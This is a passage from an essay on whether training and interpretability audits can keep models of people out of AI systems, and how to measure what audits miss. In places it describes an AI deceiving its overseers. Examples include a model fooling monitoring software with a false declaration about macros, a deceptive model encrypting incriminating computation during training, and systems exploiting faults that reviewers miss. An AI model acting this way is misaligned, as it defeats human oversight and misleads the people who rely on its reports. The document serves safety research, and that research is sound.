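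Larger dictionaries of features may not eliminate the error that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a model's activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separated this error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activations and a nonlinear part that it can't. In the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same pieces of text as small ones. The nonlinear error made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to the size of the error. Engels and colleagues think this part contains fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't claim that it contains none.

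The list also depends on chance. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders twice on the same activations with different starting weights, many features in one dictionary had no close match in the other. For GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that most affected the output had no close match. Removing the dominant direction largely fixed the problem for these top features, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features had a match. An inspector could train many autoencoders and combine their lists into a longer one, but would still not know what was missing from it.

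Autoencoders can miss rare features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic, which found that whether an autoencoder's dictionary contains a feature for a given city or chemical element depends predictably on how often that city or element appears in the network's data. A human model that is almost never active may therefore have no feature in the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a single domain explain about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, so a chemistry system might be easier to describe than a chatbot. But an autoencoder trained only on chemistry data will learn chemistry features, and the audit is meant to find features unrelated to chemistry.

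Descriptions of the features can mislead as well. In *absorption*, one of the failures that Barez and colleagues list, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so a feature labelled "person" may not activate for exactly the people who matter. As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for finding features nobody was looking for, but they do not provide a complete list of features that an inspector could check and certify.

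### Proving that the features match the network

One response is to prove mathematically that the autoencoder is a good stand-in for the network. Ladner and Althoff made the first attempt at this for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They use the term *interpretable replacement network* for a sparse autoencoder or similar tool that researchers examine in place of the original computation.

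They start with a sentence and all the versions of it that result from swapping words for synonyms. For each layer, they construct a continuous region H that contains the resulting activations. The autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the layer on this region if

|x − x̂| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every x in H

A verification program searches for the smallest δ it can prove. A separate attack searches the region for points where the error is large, and δ can't be smaller than the largest error it finds.

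Ladner and Althoff proved bounds at every layer of GPT-2, though the errors grew in the later layers. Retraining an autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered the proven bound in a middle layer by about 90%. The features were much less stable. The program could prove that a feature would persist under every variation in the region for only 2 or 3 of a sentence's 20 strongest features. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself.
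Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

These guarantees are real but narrow, since each covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence. To cover the whole network, the region proven for each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer could pass to it. In the GPT-2 layer that the paper examines most closely, the region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful replacement may still be incomplete, because it may have too few features to represent something unsafe. They suggest an error that stays large despite retraining is a sign of missing features. A very small proven error on all inputs would be good evidence that little was missing, but nobody has such a bound for a whole language model.

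### Full explanations of very small networks

Proofs can establish much more when the network is small. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks with one attention head to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The dimensions they give imply that each network has 8,320 weights. They found that the networks give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. They then turned this explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower limit on a network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test any explanation, since a better one should yield a tighter limit from a shorter proof.

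| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, much higher than the shorter proofs could guarantee, because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation doesn't cover. In practice, the unexplained parts behave like small amounts of noise, but unless someone understands how the noise combines, the proof must allow for the most harmful combination. In deeper networks, these allowances would quickly add up until the guarantee was useless.

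This rule would be even harder to satisfy for absence claims. A proof of absence would have to assume that any unexplained part of the network could contain a human model. It would also need a formal definition of a human model. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any property that someone can specify exactly, such as accuracy, but researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for information about humans.

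The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has asked how large a network anyone can explain completely. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. For ARC, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from the weights, without running it on samples. ARC scores an explanation in bits of surprise, adding bits for every coincidence that must be assumed and for any remaining gap between the predicted and actual accuracy. It considers the understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

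A network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers passes this test at about 40 bits. The analysis predicts that the network will be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which is close to the measured rate. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights. The next network it worked on seriously has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. They mostly keep track of the largest number so far, leaving out certain recent ones. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the analysis stalled. In August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton (*Miniature mathematical mysteries*, 2026) still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

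| Network | Weights | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two numbers | 10 | Full explanation |
| Second-largest of three | 32 | More or less full explanation |
| Second-largest of ten | 432 | Partial explanation |
| Largest of four | 8,320 | Proven limits on accuracy |
| Karvonen's smaller chess network | 25 million | Probing and steering |

The chess network is tiny by current standards, but it has nearly 800,000 times as many weights as the largest network that ARC believes it understands. ARC is also working on methods that would not require people to understand the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights. A method of this kind could in principle estimate how likely a network is to do something so rare that no test would trigger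 it, such as activating a dormant human model. But the algorithm has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose weights are random.

Showing that a network contains no human model doesn't strictly require a full explanation of the network. Similarly, an engineer can show that a bridge contains no copper without knowing why it stands up. An inspector might find a structural reason why a network could not hold a human model, while understanding little of what it does with crystals. This approach is much more promising if someone designs the network with the inspection in mind.

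### What Rice's theorem rules out

Hubinger, whose own scheme depends on inspection, has argued that interpretability tools cannot in general select models that have a particular behavioural property. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

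The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever manipulate anyone. For any program Q, we could write another program that runs Q silently and starts manipulating people if Q finishes. Applying the algorithm to this new program would reveal whether Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

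Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A network with fixed weights, finite precision and a maximum input length has a finite number of inputs, so an inspector could in theory try them all, as Gross and colleagues did. For a language model, this would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that has tools and memory and can run indefinitely is closer to the kind of program the theorem covers. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to what a network contains, because it is about behavior, and two networks can behave identically even if only one of them contains a human model.

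Developers need only one program that passes, and they can choose a design that is easy to check, so the checker doesn't have to work on every program. Hubinger grants that nothing rules out checking the mechanism for a property that implies the behaviour. For example, an inspector can use a system's wiring diagram to check whether any connection leads from the part that reads users' messages to the part that proposes materials. If none does, the messages can't affect the proposals.

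Some researchers are now building networks to be interpretable from the start. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), training starts from weights that implement a known algorithm, in this case one for image textures, and constraints keep the network related to that algorithm afterwards. This gives an inspector a reference point for what each part does. The paper contrasts this with networks that must express their reasoning in named concepts before they answer, and warns that such a structure doesn't by itself determine what the trained network computes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a broader case for building interpretability in, because probes and sparse autoencoders are used to look for structure that ordinary training doesn't require the model to have. Narrow systems look like good candidates for this approach, because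 their tasks are easier to specify than a chatbot's. It is unclear how much of a known algorithm would remain after training on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Hubinger has raised a second theoretical worry. He argues that even perfect tools could not verify a finished model without access to its training, because a deceptive model might have influenced that training to encrypt the incriminating computation. This extreme case presupposes a system that is already capable and hostile, but it is a good reason to examine a network's training as well as its final weights.

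### Measuring what an audit misses

None of this amounts to a working method for capable systems. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls the problem of making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. Developers who can't prove that a human model is absent can still measure how often their audit fails.

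To do this, they would plant human models in some copies of a network, leave other copies clean, and hand them all to auditors who don't know which is which. Suppose the auditors find every one of n planted models. The 95% lower confidence bound on their detection rate d is the value that satisfies

dⁿ = 0.05

For n = 30, this gives d ≈ 0.90. If the true rate were lower, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. One miss in 30 would reduce the bound to 85%, and a bound of 99% would require 299 successes in a row.

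The detection rate determines how much a clean result is worth. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the network has a human model. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

P(human model | clean audit) = π(1 − d) / [ π(1 − d) + (1 − π) ]

| Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
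| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

The first row is close to the present state of the art for subtle cases, since Anthropic's auditor found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. A clean result from such an audit barely changes the probability that a human model is present. At a 90% detection rate, a clean result is useful, but the remaining 9% chance of a human model would be a poor basis for trusting a very powerful system. If the audit also wrongly flags a fifth of clean networks, that chance rises to 11%, and the developer discards good systems.

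All these figures apply to natural human models only if auditors would find them as easily as planted ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that. Researchers can only plant the kinds of human model they have thought of, which are also the kinds their tools are designed to detect. They usually plant them with brief extra training on one theme, which may leave a concentrated trace. A human model that developed throughout training because it helped with the task may instead be mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

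Planted models also come with a clean original for comparison. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave copies of a small language model a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. They then trained *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles built from a model with one fixation consistently under-detected that fixation but could still detect the other. If a system acquired its human model during its original training, every copy has it, so there is no clean version from which to build the oracle.

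The measured rate could instead be too low for some cases. Researchers sometimes train a model to conceal what they planted, as Anthropic did in its auditing game, while a human model that arises naturally may not be concealed. A natural one that the system relies on all the time might also be easier to notice than a planted quirk. But a developer has no way to know whether their system is one of these cases.

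A fairer test would use human models that nobody planted. Researchers could train 30 chess networks on games between people, which tends to produce an internal estimate of the players' skill, and 30 on games between programs. Auditors who didn't know about skill estimates would then try to identify, from the activations and weights alone, which networks had learned something about people. The networks trained on programs' games would show how often the auditors raised false alarms. The test would still cover only one simple kind of human model in small networks, but success would be stronger evidence than finding a planted fixation with submarines.

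Lowering the probability that a system has a human model before the audit also reduces the risk, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If that probability is 10%, an audit that detects only 15% of human models and finds nothing leaves an 8.6% chance that one is present, slightly less than a 90% audit leaves when starting from even odds. Good reasons to expect that training never produced a human model can therefore reduce the risk as much as a very large improvement in the tools for finding one.

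## Can training keep human models out?

Controlling what a network learns from can give a reason to expect absence that inspecting the finished network cannot. Let D be everything that shapes training, including the data, the network's design and the developers' corrections. Let W be the finished weights, and let H be a fact about people. Training computes W from D and some random numbers, so the weights can contain no more information about H than D does:

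I(W;H) ≤ I(D;H)

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. If D contained nothing about people, an inspector could certify that the network has no human model without knowing what one looks like or where to search for it.

Real training never meets that condition, since people choose the problems and debug the program. But restricting D can still make a human model unlikely before anyone runs an audit, which can help as much as a far better audit would. A developer who relies mainly on restricting D can also keep the interpretability check out of training, which avoids teaching the network to evade it. However, data restriction and auditing may fail together, because traces of humans too subtle for a developer to filter out are probably also hard for an auditor to recognise.

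### Self-play and simulated worlds

The strictest way to limit the training data is to generate all of it from rules, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Agents that learn a cooperative game only by playing with copies of themselves tend to coordinate worse with people than agents trained with a model of human play. This suggests that self-play taught the first group little about people in particular.

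The method works only if a computer can set the problems and score the answers. A computer can do this for board games and formal proofs, but nobody can write down the rules for how a new drug affects the liver. A simulator can partly substitute for the missing rules, but it includes its programmers' assumptions.

Human judgement also gets in when developers reject designs and try again, which Kumar and Garrabrant call "outer-loop optimisation". A yes-or-no decision conveys at most one bit, so a thousand rejections add at most a thousand bits about the developers, roughly the information in a long paragraph of English. That is far less than a library of human text contains, but unfortunately it is information about which flaws the reviewers notice.

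### Filtering the training data

A system that has to learn from text needs a different approach, such as deleting the documents on an unwanted topic before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the largest test that bears closely on human models. Their topic was biology that could help someone build a weapon. They did the following:

1. Use a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic.
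2. Keep every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
3. Discard the rest, or pass them to a small classifier that judges the content and returns the harmless ones.
4. Train a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text, and an identical model on the unfiltered text, with 550 billion tokens each.

The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage, which roughly halved the share of documents discarded there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

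On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with *circuit breaking*, which retrains a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted topic. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

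The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

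The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general ability to read and reason, as the developers intended. A system with no stored knowledge of people might also be able to use whatever its prompt reveals about them. How much it could learn about them after deployment is a separate question.

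O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training text, expecting it to reduce the models' knowledge further. It didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic got results similar to those in *Deep Ignorance* with its own filter.

### Filtering single words

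Removing whole documents also discards unrelated content, and it can miss short passages on the topic in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical content while keeping the rest of biology. They used a classifier to flag medical tokens and tested two methods. In the first, they did not train the model to predict the flagged tokens. In the second, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

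With replacement, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions but did almost as well as unfiltered models in other sciences, with a slight drop in biology.

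The main weakness of filtering is that filters miss some passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it. Larger models generally learn more from fewer examples, so a filter has to get more accurate as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to delete more, though it then deletes more useful text too.

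They also found that a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, and the small difference shrank with scale. The same kind of probe had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had apparently learned to recognise medical text as unfamiliar. A probe that detects whether a passage is about a person is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about people. A better test is whether a probe can make finer distinctions, such as between a person who knows something and one who doesn't.

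### Steering a topic into a removable part

Developers can also let the network learn the unwanted topic but control which part of the network stores it. During training, each example produces a *gradient*, a list of small weight changes that would reduce the error on that example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking some of these changes depending on the data, so that examples about a chosen topic update only a chosen region of the network.

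Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. They divide the weights into θ_forget, a small region for the unwanted topic, and θ_retain, which is everything else. Training then depends on the label of each example:

- For an example of the unwanted topic, set the gradient of θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget changes.
- For an example known to be harmless, set θ_forget to zero while the network runs, so the rest learns to manage without it.
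- For an unlabelled example, train normally.

When training ends, they set θ_forget to zero permanently.

The attraction is that imperfect labels do less damage. Once labelled examples have made θ_forget good at a topic, unlabelled examples of the same topic mostly change θ_forget too, an effect that researchers call *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues measured what escapes it by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After removal, the network knew as much Spanish as an ordinary network would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

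965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage is 1 by definition for a filter that misses the same tokens, because the network learns from all of them. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

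Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the approach up to 5 billion weights. They added small modules beside the main part of each layer, one for each restricted topic. With m = 1 for a module that is switched on and m = 0 for one that is off, the layer computes

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part, which always stays on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. One training run therefore yields a model that can work with or without virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. At every size, switching a module off produced a model close to one trained on filtered data.

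When only half the training data had labels, removal was incomplete but much better than with filtering. On the removed topics, the model with its modules off performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of that remaining performance may come from general knowledge of language, which helps a model predict text on any topic. Roland and colleagues name overlap as a limit on all such methods. If the unwanted ability shares most of its mechanisms with abilities the developer wants, it may be impossible to remove without damaging them.

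### Removing a concept afterwards

*Unlearning* tries to take knowledge out of a network that already has it. One leading method, RMU, retrains the network until text on the unwanted topic produces random-looking activations while other text produces the usual ones. The result can look convincing until someone retrains the network again. Shilov and colleagues measured how much text containing biology it took for each of their models to recover an ordinary model's performance on the subject:

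| How biology was kept out or removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The model treated with RMU relearned biology about seven times faster than the masked one, presumably because most of the knowledge was still there. Roland and colleagues saw the same thing when fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of a different unlearning method.

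*Linear concept erasure* changes the activations directly. If Z labels the concept, the method finds the smallest change to the activations X that leaves a new version X̃ with

Cov(X̃, Z) = 0

The average activation is then the same for every value of Z, and no linear classifier can predict Z better than one that ignores the activations. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only concepts for which the developer has labelled examples. Nonlinear information about a concept can also survive, as it did in the chest X-ray networks, and the weights that computed the concept remain in place.

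### Disabling theory of mind

Researchers have tried to switch off trained language models' *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone believes or wants. They usually test for this ability with a story about a false belief. For example, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to say what Sam thinks the bag contains.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most to such stories. They scored each weight θⱼ by

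Fⱼ = average over stories of (∂loss/∂θⱼ)²

which estimates how much a small change to the weight would hurt. They left out weights that scored highly on ordinary text, and replaced the others at the top of the list with an average value. Changing at most 0.005% of the weights lowered the average score of Llama 3 8B from 62% to 49%, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 67% to 43%. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

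It is doubtful that these weights store theory of mind. Most of the altered models also did worse on a broad test of knowledge and had trouble repeating a passage they had just read. Wu and colleagues trace these problems to the mechanism the models use to track word positions. A model that can't keep track of a story's word order will fail questions about Sam, however well it understands belief. In Jamba, which handles positions differently, they found no weights with this effect, and its average score rose slightly. One version of Qwen improved from 19% to 55% on one false-belief task. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported the setting that lowered the scores most, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

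*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that social reasoning has some mechanisms of its own. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a version in which a small change, such as whether Ali had won or lost a competition, reversed the answer. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the difference between the two versions and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other version.

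When the neurons came from one social task, accuracy on the other social tasks fell by 7.9%, while accuracy in the other three domains fell by 2.0%. So the neurons used for social reasoning are partly separate from the rest, which is encouraging for methods that try to confine social reasoning to a module. But the models kept nearly all of their social ability. The same operation on formal reasoning cut accuracy on related tasks by 32%, which suggests that social reasoning is spread more widely or that different social tasks use different neurons.

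Completely removing human models might also damage a system's language ability. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Most instructions leave something unsaid, so a system needs pragmatic reasoning to follow them.

### Do these results carry over to people?

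*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) discusses the most direct test, which is to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and then test their theory of mind. No one appears to have published such an experiment, or one that filters out text about human psychology more broadly. The evidence that training can keep human models out of a language model therefore comes by analogy from work on keeping out biology, medicine and Spanish.

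The closest experiments concern AI systems and their oversight. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of invented scenarios, many involving deception or avoiding shutdown. The share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%. Adding stories about well-behaved AI to unfiltered data lowered the share to 9%. Ignorance may therefore not be the best way to get good behaviour, although the experiment measured what the models chose and not what they knew. O'Brien and three co-authors filtered out text about subverting oversight. Their models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

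People are much harder to filter out because they appear in nearly all of the documents, while biothreats and AI each accounted for less than a tenth. If 90% of a 500-billion-token dataset reveals something about people and a filter catches 99% of that text, the remaining 4.5 billion tokens are fifteen times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. High-quality text on biothreats is also expensive (the dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make), while text about people is free and easy to find.

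O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A fact about one supervisor's habits is precise in this sense. The understanding that people can hold false beliefs is not, because a network could learn it from detective stories, court reports, arguments about football, or corrections to earlier papers.

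Even text that never mentions a person shows signs of its author. The examples in a physics textbook and the steps it spells out show what its authors expected students to get wrong. Errors show where an author's attention lapsed, and the choice of problems shows what the author found interesting. Karvonen's chess networks learned to estimate players' skill from lists of moves, and a filter for text about people would have let all 16 million of those games through. Translating medical papers into a special-purpose language, as MIRI suggests, would remove the prose style but not the choice of which facts to study.

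Gradient routing has a related difficulty. It could confine what a network learns from novels and psychology papers to one module, and absorption might then draw in what it learns from unlabelled passages about people. But if understanding people helps the network predict nearly every document, the module would have to be on nearly all the time, or the rest of the network would learn to understand people too.

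Small experiments could also give false reassurance. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked several models through training and found that performance on false-belief stories improved only in the larger ones, and only after training on a lot of text. The Pythia models, which were trained on less text, performed at chance at every size. A small filtered model might therefore fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons unrelated to the filter, so a fair comparison needs an unfiltered model that passes.

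All these obstacles are much smaller for a narrow system that doesn't learn from prose. A developer can list the sources of human influence on a crystal database, remove fields such as the name of the laboratory, and add computer-generated structures that no chemist chose. The methods are least certain to work for systems that must read scientific papers, and those systems would probably be the most useful for research.

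### Hiding people from a system that keeps improving

Christiano considered a related plan in 2021, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. If the system knew too little about people and its own training to make that prediction, honesty might be easier to learn.

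He decided against it for three reasons. Human artefacts reveal how people think and which concepts come naturally to them, and a system could use this to guess the answers people expect. The training answers also show how humans describe the world, and they can't be hidden from a system that has to learn from them. Finally, he distrusted "security through obscurity", which means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a defence works. Cryptographers prefer to protect a single secret key and assume that attackers know everything else. Keeping a fixed set of facts about people from an increasingly capable learner is more like relying on the whole design staying secret.

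The point about training answers applies mainly to assistants. A network like MatterGen is not trained on human answers, so it has no human way of describing the world to copy. The worry about obscurity applies to any system that keeps getting better at drawing inferences from its data, because a later network may be able to learn from traces that today's network can't use. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well, but he was willing to return to hiding information if those failed.

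A reply under the post explores how to enforce such ignorance. A second program, the adversary, tries to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and training penalises the system whenever the adversary succeeds. But an adversary that already has those facts can answer correctly without extracting anything. An adversary with too little time or computing power to learn them might miss information that is only lightly disguised in the system's states. Properly measuring the mutual information between those states and facts about people would require repeating all of training in worlds where humans are different.

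Comparing relearning speeds is a partial way around this. A developer could fine-tune copies of the system and of a control network that had no access to human data, using the same records of human behaviour, and compare how quickly each learns to predict them. For a chess network the records could be games between people, and for a materials system, chemists' choices of what to make next. If the system learned much faster than the control, it probably already contained some information about people. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that treat resistance to this kind of retraining as strong evidence that a model lacks the mechanisms for a capability. Equal speeds would be reassuring, but only about the kinds of behaviour in the records. The system could still encode which errors its reviewers tend to miss, if nothing in the records depended on it.

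## Would a system without human models be unable to manipulate people?

Suppose a developer has good reason to believe that a powerful materials system contains no human model. The argument for trusting that system would go roughly like this:

1. To manipulate people deliberately, a system has to predict how they will react to its outputs.
2. It can't make those predictions without a human model.
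3. So a system without a human model can't manipulate people deliberately.
4. Deliberate manipulation is the main way in which such a system could mislead the people who run it.
5. So removing human models removes most of that danger.

Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that a good psychological model makes it much easier to manipulate supervisors, hide activity from them or break into secure systems, which leaves open that a system might do some of this without one. The first three steps still hold up fairly well. Step 4 is much more doubtful, because training can produce misleading outputs even if nothing in the system predicts anyone's reaction.

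### Why planning needs a prediction

A system that plans compares its possible outputs by what each would lead to. If a is an output, r is a way people might react to it, and V(r) is how much that reaction would help the system's goal, then as far as people are concerned

value of a = Σᵣ P(r | a) V(r)

A system with no information about how reactions depend on its output has the same P(r | a) for every a. The sum is then the same for every output, so planning gives the system no reason to prefer a misleading report to an honest one. This is good support for step 1, but very little information would be enough to change the result. A system that had learned only that reviewers approve long reports more often than short ones could plan to exploit that.

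Step 2 is true almost by definition, because any usable information about people's reactions counts as a human model. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the absence claim covers. A system might have no information about humans in particular but still have a model of agents in general. Without ever having encountered a person, it could work out that any evaluator can reject a design only for faults the evaluator notices. It would not know which faults people tend to miss, but it might still try to make faults in its designs harder to see.

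A system could also deceive people by fooling their monitoring software. The supervisors of a large system will mostly read reports from automated monitors, and fooling a monitor requires knowledge of the monitor, not of people. Claude Mythos Preview's false declaration about macros may have been an example. To prevent this, a developer would also have to exclude knowledge of monitors, which is closer to Hubinger's ban on all outside-world cognition than to a ban on human models.

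(A system that has no human model at first and learns one later is a separate problem.)

### How much a manipulator has to know

Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how detailed a human model needs to be, though most were not designed to study manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The two are harder to separate when some of the reasons are false, as they were in several of these experiments.

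In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, or trained the model on such information together with nine personal facts, such as age and political party. In others, they changed the model's instructions, or had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

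| Change | Average gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Sending the most promising of 12 or more replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |

No version of tailoring added more than 1 point. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by asking about the listener's experiences. Choosing among replies helped much less with models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average.

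Other research supports this. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that targeted messages persuade people much more than a single generic one. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 in a typical conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). When the researchers restricted a model to the speed and length of a human debater's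 writing, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

A manipulator therefore doesn't need a detailed model of the individual, and a system that passes a check for user models could still be very persuasive. These experiments don't show that a system could manipulate people without any human model, because every model tested had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and had plenty of general knowledge about which arguments people find convincing. Nobody has tested a system that lacks this knowledge, and such a system probably couldn't hold a conversation about politics.

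The finding about quantity may still apply to technical systems. Engineers who review a transit design receive a long document of metrics and arguments. If the number of claims sways people regardless of accuracy, a system that writes exhaustive reports could gain more trust than it deserves without predicting anything about its readers.

Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while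 the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had little effect even though it had some information about each user, namely their prior view on the policy. But the policy may not have come up often, so the experiment doesn't show that covert argument is weaker than the same amount of open argument.

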